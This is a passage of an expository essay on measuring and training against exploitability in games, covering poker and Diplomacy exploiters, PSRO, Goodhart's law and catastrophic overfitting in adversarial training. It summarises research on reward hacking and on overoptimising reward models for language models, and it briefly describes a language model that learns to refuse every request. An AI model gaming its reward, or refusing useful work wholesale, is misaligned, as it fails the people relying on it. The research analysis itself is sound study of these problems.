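| Also a pot-sized or all-in bet, last two rounds | 4.04 | 3.85 | 4.02 | 2.60 |
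| 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 2.43 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 5.06 | 4.68 | 3.76 | 3.30 |

The researchers concluded with 97.5% confidence that every program was exploitable for more than 3.18 big blinds a hand, whereas folding every hand loses 0.75. Each match among the top three programs in the competition was decided by under 0.024 big blinds a hand, and the results did not reveal these weaknesses, which were more than a hundred times larger. All four programs play from the solution of a simplified form of poker, and most of the losses came from the way they group similar hands.

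The third row is a warning about the method itself. An exploiter with 56 bet sizes in every round has more options than one that must wait, yet against the first three programs it won far less. It bets as soon as its chance of winning looks good, which drives opponents out early or commits its money before it has seen the remaining cards. By this test alone, both versions of Hyperborean would look safer than folding every hand, and Act1 would look the weakest of the four. With the early betting removed, Act1 comes out as the least exploitable. (Slumbot beat it in the competition all the same.)

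The estimate also had the wrong sign for a fifth program, which distinguished all the cards but considered only a few bet sizes. A full best response limited to those bets won 0.09 big blinds a hand from it, whereas local best response with the same bets lost 0.54. With 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, local best response won 2.40.

Timbers and colleagues' learned exploiter doesn't use the poker rules of thumb. It samples the opponent's hidden cards with the exact probabilities that the opponent's strategy implies, then searches ahead from each sample. A neural network picks out promising moves and predicts results, and it learns from the outcomes of the search and of finished games. Against a random player in Leduc poker, the exploiter found 99.6% of the known weakness when it stored a separate estimate for each situation, but 85.9% when it used a neural network.

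The exploiter's most instructive failure was in chess, where it beat an early version of the researchers' AlphaZero program but could not beat versions with at least twice as much training. The program was still not especially strong, as it could not beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5. Timbers and colleagues think that the exploiter, which started from random play, never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. A low score can therefore result from the exploiter's failure to learn, so it is not enough to show that a program is robust.

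It also takes a lot of computation. In Leduc poker, the learned exploiter took 150 seconds to do what an exact calculation does in 30 millionths of a second. For the large games, it ran for a day on 68 of Google's specialised machine-learning chips. A training method that needs a new best response at every step cannot repeat that much computation each time.

*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* shows that two exploiters can give different results against the same agents. Both sample likely moves by the other six players, try a set of candidate moves and pick the one with the best predicted result. The "few-shot" exploiter takes its candidates from a network that imitates human players, and its predictions from an unrelated training run. The best exploiter the researchers found takes candidates from both that network and the agent it is attacking, and uses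 that agent's predictions.

The researchers compared two agents, FPPI-1 and FPPI-2, trained with different approximations of fictitious play. With four samples of the other players' moves, the few-shot exploiter gave lower bounds on exploitability of 0.140 for FPPI-2 and 0.262 for FPPI-1, where a win counts as 1. The best exploiter reversed the order, with bounds of 0.411 for FPPI-2 and 0.364 for FPPI-1. Over the course of training, the few-shot figure fell while the strongest exploit hardly changed, so a trainer with only the few-shot exploiter would have reported progress that was not found with the stronger one. Diplomacy has seven players, so even an exact figure would not carry the two-player guarantee, but the measurement problem is the same.

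### Do methods built on best responses work better?

If the goal is low exploitability, it seems natural to train with methods designed to lower it. Rudolph and colleagues tested this idea in five games that are large enough to be interesting but small enough for exploitability to be measured exactly. One is a form of Liar's Dice in which each player hides two five-sided dice. The other four are versions of tic-tac-toe and of Hex on a three-by-three board, in which players cannot see each other's moves. In the "abrupt" versions, a player who tries an occupied cell loses the turn. Counting situations that a player cannot tell apart as one, the games have between 6 million and 27 million decision points, compared with 936 in Leduc poker.

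To compute exploitability exactly, Rudolph and colleagues write each player's strategy as a vector, $x$ or $y$, with an entry for each sequence of that player's own actions. The expected payoff is $x^\top A y$, where the matrix $A$ holds the payoffs. Multiplying $A$ by the opponent's vector gives the value of each sequence against that opponent, and one backward pass through the player's own decisions finds the best response. The vectors are about a thousand times smaller than the full game tree, and the program calculates the entries of $A$ as needed instead of storing them. Each measurement takes about 30 to 90 seconds.

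They compared seven algorithms. NFSP approximates fictitious play. PSRO builds up a collection of best responses, each trained against an equilibrium mixture of the earlier ones. ESCHER is based on CFR, and R-NaD changes the rewards so that ordinary learning settles down. The other three, PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent, are generic policy gradient methods, which adjust a strategy towards actions that earn more, without any best responses. The update in magnetic mirror descent is

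$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[q(a)] - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho) - \frac{1}{\eta}\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_t)$$

where $q(a)$ is the estimated value of an action and KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The first term favours actions that do well. The second pulls the strategy towards a fixed reference $\rho$, such as uniformly random play, and the third keeps each step small. PPO and PPG have parts that do roughly the same three jobs.

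Over 7,000 training runs, the three generic methods had the lowest exploitability, at about the same level. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO mostly did badly, though some of its runs found an equilibrium in one version of Hex, and ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. The methods ranked similarly in matches between the trained agents. PPO beat NFSP by 0.09 a game in Liar's Dice and 0.28 in the standard hidden tic-tac-toe, and it beat PSRO by 0.49 and 0.37 in the same two games. The generic methods differed by no more than 0.03 in any game. In these games, lower exploitability was associated with better results against the other agents.

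This counts against the idea that one must train against best responses, but not against exploitability as a goal. Weak approximations of the best response only partly explain it. When Rudolph and colleagues ran fictitious play in a table, without neural networks, exploitability after 512 rounds was still 0.19 in abrupt Hex and 0.29 in abrupt tic-tac-toe, while a variant of CFR had reached 0.001 or less in both. PSRO also did not benefit from much longer training for each best response. In the sweep that tested this, at least three quarters of the settings in each of the four board games ended up as exploitable as possible, probably because longer training left time for fewer rounds.

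The generic methods did well only when the bonus for random play had an unusually high weight. The best results came with weights between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults for PPO in popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01. Someone who tried PPO with the defaults could reasonably have concluded that self-play fails in games with hidden information.

The researchers still used exploitability to choose the settings for these runs. They tried 50 configurations of each algorithm in each game and kept the five with the lowest average exploitability. They then retrained those five from ten new random starting points and reported the new results, so that lucky runs in the first round would not inflate the reported performance. In a game too large for exact measurement, a trainer would have to choose the settings using an estimate of exploitability, and the weaknesses that the estimate missed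 would influence the choice.

Rudolph and colleagues do not claim that their results are conclusive. Four of their five games are much alike, they tested only the original versions of NFSP and PSRO, and all the algorithms seemed likely to keep improving past the 10-million-step limit. They also did not test exploitability descent or *ApproxED*. Their results suggest that a trainer can reach low exploitability without training directly against best responses, and that proponents of more elaborate methods have to show that those methods do better.

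### Where the guarantee stops

The proof of the folk theorem cancels the payoffs that the players received, which works only if one player's gain is the other's loss. Outside zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy can do badly against strangers, who may be playing a different equilibrium. No driver gains by changing sides if everyone drives on the left, or if everyone drives on the right, but a driver who keeps left in a country that drives on the right will crash. This cannot happen in two-player zero-sum games, because a strategy from one equilibrium is just as safe against a strategy from another.

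*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* explains that with more than two players, low regret leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint plan from which no player would gain by committing to a fixed action in advance. The plan may link the players' choices, for example by having two of them always attack the same neighbour in the same turn. It need not split into separate strategies that each player could use alone, so the guarantee may not apply to any single strategy.

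Even with two players and opposite interests, the exploiter has to be strong enough, and it is possible to say how strong. Suppose its winnings $M$ come within some margin $\delta$ of the true exploitability for every strategy. Let $\hat{\pi}$ be the strategy with the lowest $M$ and $\pi^*$ an equilibrium strategy. Then

$$E(\hat{\pi}) \leq M(\hat{\pi}) + \delta \leq M(\pi^*) + \delta \leq E(\pi^*) + \delta = \delta$$

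so a trainer who minimises $M$ ends up with an exploitability of at most $\delta$. An imperfect exploiter is good enough if its errors are small everywhere. For the poker program that distinguished all the cards, local best response with the restricted bets was off by 0.63 big blinds a hand, seven times the exploitability that it should have found.

The margin has to hold for the strategy at the end of training. Researchers have mostly checked their exploiters on players who always call or act at random, because the exact exploitability of those players is easy to calculate. Those players never trained against the exploiter, but a strategy that did is the most likely to have kept only the weaknesses the exploiter misses.

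## The case that any measured weakness will be overfitted

Perhaps we should expect a strategy trained against an exploiter to keep the weaknesses that the exploiter misses. A weakness score is a proxy, and reinforcement-learning researchers have shown in several ways that optimising an imperfect proxy can end up harming the goal. Most of their results are about a single learner with a fixed reward. Training against a frozen exploiter fits that description, because the exploiter is then part of the learner's environment and the payoff against it is the reward. It is less clear what the results imply when the trainer keeps retraining the exploiter.

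### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the goal. Let $J_P(\pi)$ and $J_G(\pi)$ be the average total reward of policy $\pi$ under the proxy and under the goal. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies with

$$J_P(\pi) < J_P(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_G(\pi) > J_G(\pi')$$

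"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, even though it ignores the kitchen, because it never ranks the worse of two plans higher.

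That holds only while the robot makes a definite choice about each room. If it can also decide by coin toss, the proxy can rank a worse plan above a better one. Cleaning the attic half the time earns 0.5 under both the proxy and the goal, while cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the goal.

Skalse and colleagues proved that if the learner can vary its action probabilities freely, even within a small range, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the goal does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The proof uses a policy's visit counts, which record how often on average it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The average reward is a weighted sum of these counts, so the proxy and the goal are both linear functions of them. Unless one of these functions is constant or both increase in exactly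 the same direction, a small step in some direction raises one and lowers the other, which gives two policies that the proxy and the goal rank in opposite orders. Limiting the learner to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because small steps in every direction are still possible.

For any finite list of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that isn't trivial and doesn't copy the goal's ranking, provided the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this condition, which was missing from the original theorem. A trainer choosing among a hundred saved versions of a system could therefore have a safe proxy in principle, but the theorem does not show that a weakness score is one.

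These theorems compare two rewards in the same environment, whereas changing the opponent changes how the game unfolds, but the argument still works. Rudolph and colleagues computed exploitability using the payoff $x^\top A y$, which is linear in the system's own strategy vector $x$ for any fixed opponent $y$ and stays linear when averaged over a field of opponents. The payoff against one exploiter and the payoff in general play are therefore both linear functions of $x$, as the proof requires.

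Suppose the exploiter always plays rock, and the field plays rock 45% of the time, scissors 45% and paper 10%. A system that always plays paper averages 1 point a game against the exploiter but breaks even against the field. A system that plays rock a third of the time and paper two thirds averages 0.67 against the exploiter but 0.12 against the field. Scores against the exploiter would always rank systems in the same order as scores against the field only if the field played rock more than a third of the time and split the rest evenly between paper and scissors.

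*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* reaches a similar conclusion for learned simulators. Two models of an environment will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders unless they rank all policies identically or one of them makes every policy equally good. The paper also gives a limit on the size of these disagreements. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1, the planner looks about $h$ steps ahead, and the models' predictions differ by at most $\delta$ in probability. When the models rank two policies in opposite orders, the gap between those policies is then at most about $h^2\delta$ in at least one model. With 10 steps and a 1% difference, that is 1 point out of a possible 10. For a learner, changing the opponent also changes how the environment responds. But if two opponents always reply differently in even one position, $\delta = 1$ and the limit is at least as large as the total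 reward at stake, so it offers a game-playing system no protection.

Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability alone does not show that training will go wrong. Their definition also counts pairs of policies that training would never reach, as with a dishwashing robot that happens to solve climate change. Their theorem supports the claim that almost any weakness score *could* mislead a trainer, but not that it will.

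### Why training helps first and harms later

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains how training on a proxy can end up reversing its gains on the goal. The visit counts of all possible policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces. The proxy and the goal each have an arrow pointing in the direction in which that reward increases fastest. If the arrows are less than 90 degrees apart, moving a policy inside the polytope along the proxy's arrow also improves it on the goal.

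When the policy reaches a face, it can no longer move straight ahead, so it slides along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy. This may lower the goal, but only if the angle between the proxy's arrow and the goal's arrow is larger than the angle between the proxy's arrow and the perpendicular to the face. Along the path of steepest ascent, the second angle shrinks with each new face, so the risk grows with further training.

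In rock-paper-scissors the polytope is a triangle with one move at each corner. A system that starts with the equal mixture and trains against the rock player first replaces scissors with paper. When it has no scissors left, it replaces rock with paper. Against the field described above, its results are:

| Rock, paper, scissors | Payoff against the exploiter | Payoff against the field |
|---|---|---|
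| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.33, 0.67, 0 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |

The arrows are 60 degrees apart, and the proxy's arrow is 30 degrees from the perpendicular to the edge. The payoff against the field can therefore fall along the edge, and in this case it does.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimising a proxy eventually lowers the score on the true goal. They generated thousands of small environments, including grids, trees and random ones. In each, they drew two random rewards, took one as the goal, and blended in more and more of the other to make ten proxies. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. The score on the goal dropped below its earlier peak in 19.3% of about 30,400 cases. This percentage depends on how they drew the rewards, so it is not an estimate for self-play, but it does show that an imperfect proxy can often be fully optimised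 without such a drop.

Their explanation also leads to a stopping rule. The trainer tracks how much the proxy gains per unit of distance the policy moves through the polytope. This rate is highest at the start and drops when the policy has to turn. If the angle between the proxy and the goal is at most $\theta$, training should stop once the rate falls below $\sin\theta$ times its maximum. In the example, the rate falls to half its maximum at the edge of the triangle. A trainer who correctly assumes 60 degrees stops there, because $\sin 60°$ is 0.87, and keeps the 0.12, while one who assumes 20 degrees continues, because $\sin 20°$ is 0.34, and ends up with nothing.

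Stopping early loses reward when the proxy is better than the trainer feared. If the field were all rock players, stopping at the edge would give up a third of the available winnings. In the experiments, where the researchers knew the true angle, the rule prevented every drop but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type of environment.

It's hard to see how a trainer would use this rule in self-play. Estimating the angle for general play requires matches against the field, and a trainer who can run those matches can watch the results instead. Exploitability has no single angle to estimate, because the best response changes as the system changes, which also changes the direction in which the system should improve.

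### Overoptimisation curves

In 2022 OpenAI researchers measured how performance on a goal rises and falls as a language model optimises a learned reward. Paying people to grade answers at every stage would have cost too much, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a large "gold" reward model instead. The researchers used it to compare the answers in 100,000 pairs, trained smaller proxy reward models on these comparisons, and recorded the gold score as a language model optimised each proxy.

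They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original, a measure of how far the model has moved. The gold scores followed the curves

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

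where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and the method. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning.

Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, values chosen only for illustration. The best-of-$n$ curve then peaks at $d = 2$ with a gold score of 1. The KL divergence for this method is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so the peak comes at about 150 answers. With 60,000 answers, about 400 times as many and the most the researchers tried, $d$ is 3.16 and the gold score falls to 0.66.

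The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so they were safer to optimise. With a language model five times as large, the gold score peaked at nearly the same distance.

The gold score still peaks and then falls when there is no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score. The curve used for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

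The original study attributes the fall mainly to the proxy misjudging answers unlike its training data. A game with sound rules doesn't have this problem, because the rules identify the winner correctly even when the play is unusual. An exploiter's score is misleading because it leaves out other opponents, and these experiments don't show that it should follow the same curve. The results apply more directly to language-model self-play when a trained model grades the answers, since that grader can also misjudge unfamiliar answers.

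### Heavy-tailed errors

Regressional Goodhart cannot explain these peaks, because ordinary noise slows the goal's rise without reversing it. For example, if the noise is independent and normally distributed, with a quarter of the goal's variance, the goal still rises by an average of 0.8 points for each extra point on the proxy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the outcome can be much worse if large errors are more common than in a normal distribution.

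They study selection, such as when a trainer keeps the best-scoring of many saved systems. Each candidate's score is $P = G + \xi$, where $G$ is its true value and $\xi$ is an error independent of $G$. Suppose half the candidates are good, with $G = 1$, and half are bad, with $G = 0$. A candidate with score $m$ is either good with an error of $m - 1$ or bad with an error of $m$. The odds that it is good are therefore $f(m-1)/f(m)$, where $f$ is the probability density of the error.

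| Distribution of errors | Good at $m = 2$ | Good at $m = 10$ | Good at $m = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 82% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Power law, $f(x) = 2/x^3$ for $x \geq 1$ | 89% | 58% | 51% |

With normal errors, a very high score is excellent evidence that a candidate is good, because an error large enough to produce that score is very unlikely. With exponential errors, higher scores stop adding information. With power-law errors, a score of 100 almost certainly comes from a huge error, which good and bad candidates are about equally likely to have. A trainer who picks that candidate does little better than chance, and much worse than one who picks a candidate with a score of 2.

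El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove versions of this for goals that vary continuously. When the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation between score and goal among the top candidates shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation turns negative, which they call the strong form of Goodhart's law. With such errors, they advise keeping at least a top fraction of about $\sqrt{\rho^{-2} - 1}$, where $\rho$ is the overall correlation between score and goal. For a correlation of 0.9, that minimum is roughly the top half. Picking the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

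In self-play, the error is the weakness that the exploiters miss. In a game such as Go, the worst possible result is losing every game, so the error is bounded and cannot follow a true power law. It can still be large compared with the weakness the exploiters find, as it was for the poker programs when local best response bet too early.

The assumption of independence also fails, because the worst systems have the most room for error. If a system breaks even against its exploiters, the measurement misses all of its exploitability. That error is only 0.1 for a system with an exploitability of 0.1, but it is as large as the game allows for a system whose best response would beat it every time. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case, which is of this kind, the errors have the thickest tails for the worst candidates, and selecting on the score can make the expected goal fall without limit. Bounded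 payoffs rule out an unlimited fall, but a trainer who selects hard for low measured weakness may still favour systems with large weaknesses that the exploiters miss.

### Catastrophic overfitting in image classifiers

The closest experimental parallel to training against an exploiter comes from image recognition. Small changes to a picture, often invisible to people, can make a neural network mislabel it. In adversarial training, the trainer looks for the most damaging changes to each picture and trains the network on the altered pictures. Ideally this solves

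$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x_i + \delta), y_i)$$

where $\ell$ is the error of network $f_\theta$ on picture $x_i$ with label $y_i$, and no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. The inner maximum plays the role of a best response.

Finding the true maximum is too slow, so trainers approximate it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the error, then changes all the pixels that way in one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates after each one, so the attack is stronger but takes more computation.

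In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) compared the two on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They tested every network with a strong version of PGD that took 50 steps from each of ten starting points.

| Attack used in training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under strong PGD | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
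| FGSM from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| The same with a slightly larger step | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| The same with a step twice the limit $\epsilon$ | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| PGD with 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

A network that guessed at random would be right 10% of the time, so a score of zero is a total collapse. Wong and colleagues call this catastrophic overfitting and attribute it to the network learning to resist only the narrow range of changes that the single-step attack produces. The collapsed networks did better on unaltered pictures than the one trained with PGD, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. This is an extreme case of incomplete detection, because the networks performed well in general but had no resistance to the stronger attack.

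Starting the attack from a random point takes little extra computation, but later work found that it only partly prevents the collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it delayed the collapse from the 20th pass through the training pictures to the 70th. According to *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), it also falls short when larger changes are permitted. With the limit doubled, accuracy under PGD was 22.24%, compared with 30.65% for a network trained with PGD. According to the same paper, the random start helps because it makes the changes smaller on average, which makes the single-step approximation more accurate. Consistent with this, *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) reports no collapse when the single step is only half the limit.

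*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found a more useful remedy. The researchers dropped the random start and let the network collapse, but each time it did, they repaired the damage by switching to PGD, a stronger attack, for a few batches of images. The network ended up robust despite several collapses, while training with a random start and no PGD failed after about 15,000 batches.

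The trainer computes FGSM afresh for every batch against the current network, so it is not a frozen exploiter, yet the network still overfits to it. FGSM calculates its changes from the network's own gradients, so the network can defeat it by making those gradients misleading. A self-play exploiter that learns from wins and losses does not depend on those gradients, but it can still fail in other ways, as Timbers and colleagues' exploiter did at chess.

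### Proxies that move with the policy

Most of the theory assumes that the proxy stays fixed throughout training. A trainer can instead replace the exploiter whenever the system learns to beat it, hoping that a changing proxy will avoid Goodhart's law.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* includes a calculation that bears on this. Suppose the trainer divides a run of length $d$ into $k$ equal stretches and trains a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each one. If every new model is as good as the first and the distances add up, the gold score becomes

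$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

This is the same as $k$ short runs of length $d/k$, so the peak is $k$ times as high and $k$ times as far away. A trainer who carries on without further updates will still pass it. But if the trainer updates the proxy often enough to end every short run before its peak, the gold score never falls. This result depends on the new proxies being as good as the first, and the researchers expected the formula to fail for very short runs. Updating also doesn't reduce the shortfall from ordinary noise.

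Retraining an exploiter may not change the proxy. Let $D'$ be the set of all strategies that the retraining method could produce. If each round finds the most damaging member of $D'$, the trainer is minimising $M_{D'}$, the worst result against that set. The exploiter changes from round to round, but $M_{D'}$ is a fixed function of the system's strategy, and training can overfit to it like any other. Catastrophic overfitting fits this pattern, since the single-step attack computes new perturbations for each new network but always uses the same method.

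Adding exploiters to the set does not make the score unhackable with respect to general play either. The direction that lowers $M_{D'}$ fastest depends on which exploiter is currently doing the most damage, whereas general play always improves fastest in the same direction. If the exploiters are countered by different changes, that direction can match at most one of them. However, if $D'$ contains a best response to every strategy the system could adopt, $M_{D'}$ equals exploitability, so there is no gap between the two to overfit. Real exploiters depend on luck, training time and their starting point, so they may not find the best strategy in $D'$. In that case the score is not a fixed function, and the theorems about fixed proxies do not strictly apply.

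In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers cannot know in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm, and should therefore set a firm limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI systems. They mention that a model can change the environment that supplies its objective, but leave this out of their argument because they consider the research too preliminary. They expect that including it would strengthen their conclusion. This expectation seems doubtful for self-play, where the trainer changes the exploiter to find the weaknesses that remain. A trainer also does not always need to know the danger point in advance, if tests during training can show when the system has passed it.

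Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, see more danger in fixed targets. They criticise developers for training against frozen reward models and static tests when people and other AI systems will adapt to whatever the developers release. They argue that the harder a system exploits patterns in past data, the faster others adapt and make those patterns useless. They call for tests with opponents that adapt, but their position paper does not show that training against such opponents avoids overfitting. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a reason for caution, because in their simplified simulation of a recommender system whose suggestions change what its user likes, that feedback was enough to produce the strong form of Goodhart's law.

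Changing the exploiters used to measure weakness seems to help only if the new ones can find weaknesses that the old ones could not. The image classifier recovered from its collapses because the researchers had a stronger attack ready. In Go or no-limit poker, the exploiter used in training may already be the strongest one available.

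## The case for training against many changing exploiters

A third view holds that the trainer does not need to keep a stronger exploiter in reserve. Its supporters accept that training against any single exploiter will probably go wrong, but they still consider measured weakness a sound target if the exploiters are varied and keep adapting to the system, and if training also includes ordinary games. Many mediocre exploiters might then be as useful as one excellent one, because a change that hides a weakness from some of them could expose it to others.

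### Does Goodhart's law need a static target?

The argument starts from the claim that Goodhart's law is about static objectives. A system that optimises a fixed measure can settle into failings that the measure doesn't detect, and stay there. If the objective is instead the result of a game against opponents who also learn, those opponents can target any weakness the system still has. They only have to keep finding situations in which it fails, even if this doesn't push it steadily towards the trainer's goal. A system that faces an endless supply of new failures cannot memorise a fix for each one, so it has to learn something general.

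One objection is that training against many changing exploiters only moves the proxy, because the system can overfit to whatever selects the opponents and judges the results. In a game with sound rules, the weak point is the range of opponents.

Suppose an exploiter in rock-paper-scissors can learn to play rock, paper or any mixture of the two, but never learns to play scissors. The system starts by playing rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$, where its exploitability is 0.3. Its best answer to this exploiter is $(0, 0.67, 0.33)$, which wins a third of a point a game whether the exploiter plays rock or paper. Measured weakness falls from 0.3 to −0.33. But an opponent who plays scissors would win 0.67 a game, so exploitability has more than doubled, even though the trainer retrained the exploiter after every change to the system.

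Adaptation therefore helps only against weaknesses the exploiters can discover. Together, they must be able to find a near-best response to whatever strategy the system ends up with. No single exploiter has to do this for every strategy, but in a large game nobody has a list of the moves the exploiters would need to cover.

Learning opponents also have to stay evenly matched, because if one side gets far ahead, the other stops improving. This happened in chess to Timbers and colleagues' exploiter, which never won a game.

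The ordinary games protect $V$, while the varied exploiters are meant to keep $M$ close to $E$. Suppose a trainer teaches a language model to resist an attacker model that writes prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. A model that refuses every request will defeat every attacker, however varied and adaptive, but it will be useless. Blanket refusal becomes a losing strategy only if training also includes ordinary requests and rewards helpful answers to them.

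### Policy-space response oracles

The best-known method of this kind is policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. Each player has a collection of strategies, which at first contains only one that moves at random. The method then repeats four steps:

1. Play every strategy in one player's collection against every strategy in the other's, and record the average results in a table.
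2. Treat the table as a small game in which each move is the choice of a strategy, and calculate a mixture of strategies for each player.
3. For each player, train a new strategy with reinforcement learning against opponents sampled from the other player's mixture. The opponents stay frozen, so this is an ordinary single-learner problem.
4. Add the new strategies to the collections and return to the first step.

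Several older methods differ from PSRO only in how they choose the mixture. Putting all the weight on the newest strategy gives the simple procedure that cycles forever in rock-paper-scissors. Equal weights give fictitious play. Using an equilibrium of the small game as the mixture gives the double oracle algorithm, on which Lanctot and colleagues based PSRO.

Suppose PSRO starts with both players using "always rock" in rock-paper-scissors. The best response is "always paper", which PSRO adds to its collection. In the game with only rock and paper, the equilibrium is to play paper every time, so PSRO next adds "always scissors". Unlike simple self-play, it still has rock in the collection at this point. With all three moves available, the equilibrium is the equal mixture, which no new strategy can beat, so PSRO stops.

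Lanctot and colleagues warned that a new strategy trained only against equilibrium opponents gets no practice in situations those opponents never create. They therefore guaranteed every strategy in the collection a minimum share of the games.

They also measured how badly agents overfit when two of them learn side by side. They ran the same training several times with different random seeds, so that each run produced a pair of players, and then matched players from different runs. If $\bar{D}$ is the average reward of the original pairs and $\bar{O}$ that of the new pairs, the proportional loss is

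$$R = \frac{\bar{D} - \bar{O}}{\bar{D}}$$

The loss was large in laser tag, a grid game in which players score by hitting each other with a beam of light. The table compares ordinary side-by-side learning with a faster approximation of PSRO that trains ten levels of strategies in parallel.

| Map | Training | Reward with own partner | Reward with a stranger | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | Side by side | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
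| Smallest | Parallel PSRO | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.5% |
| Largest | Side by side | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Largest | Parallel PSRO | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.0% |

The agents from the parallel method did slightly worse with their own partners and much better with strangers, which is the opposite of a Goodhart failure. Someone who looked only at results between training partners would have preferred the agents trained side by side. Most of the benefit came from the first few levels. On the largest map, three levels cut the loss to 24.6% and five cut it to 15.6%.

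The figures are limited evidence about strength because the reward adds up both players' points and players lose no points for being hit. A low score therefore means that strangers hit each other less often, not that one of them is easy to beat. The strangers also came from the same training method. In two other grid games, where players collect apples or walk to a destination, players trained side by side scored almost as well with strangers as with their training partners, presumably because players in those games hardly depend on each other.

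In Leduc poker, Lanctot and colleagues found that variety did not move $E$ and $V$ in the same direction. PSRO and its parallel version won more from a set of fixed opponents than NFSP, the approximation of fictitious play, but NFSP ended with lower exploitability. The researchers suggest that PSRO had learned to exploit flaws in weaker players and gave up some safety to do so.

### A larger collection can give a worse player

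If PSRO runs until no new best response exists, it ends at an equilibrium, but in a large game this takes too long. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows that stopping early is risky because the player that PSRO returns can become more exploitable from one round to the next, and may finish more exploitable than it began. According to *Self-Play PSRO* (2022), there is no limit on how far exploitability can rise before the method converges.

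McAleer and colleagues illustrate this with a game of three strategies. Their figures fit a game in which B beats A by 1 point, C beats B by 2, and A ties with C. Both players start with A, which loses 1 to its best response, B. PSRO then adds B. In the game restricted to A and B, the equilibrium is to play B every time, which loses 2 to C. Exploitability has doubled even though PSRO worked as designed. (McAleer and colleagues add up the two players' losses, so by their measure it rises from 2 to 4.) The next round adds C, which loses to neither A nor B, and exploitability drops to 0.

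Measured weakness would not reflect any of this. In a symmetric game, an equilibrium of the small game never loses on average to any strategy in the collection. So if the trainer uses the collection as the set of exploiters, $M$ is 0 after every round, while $E$ goes from 1 to 2 to 0.

McAleer and colleagues fix this by solving a game in which only one player, instead of both, is limited to its collection, and the opponent can use any strategy. The solution is the least exploitable mixture that the collection allows. In the example, this mixture is two thirds A and one third B, which loses at most 0.67. Exploitability can then never rise, because every mixture available in one round is still available in the next.

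For large games, where an exact best response is infeasible to compute, McAleer and colleagues train a single exploiter continuously against the mixture and keep adjusting the mixture to do better against it. This version loses the guarantee, but in their experiments it beat PSRO every time and tended not to become more exploitable.

Early stopping may also help to explain why PSRO did so badly in Rudolph and colleagues' comparison, where every run had a fixed budget.

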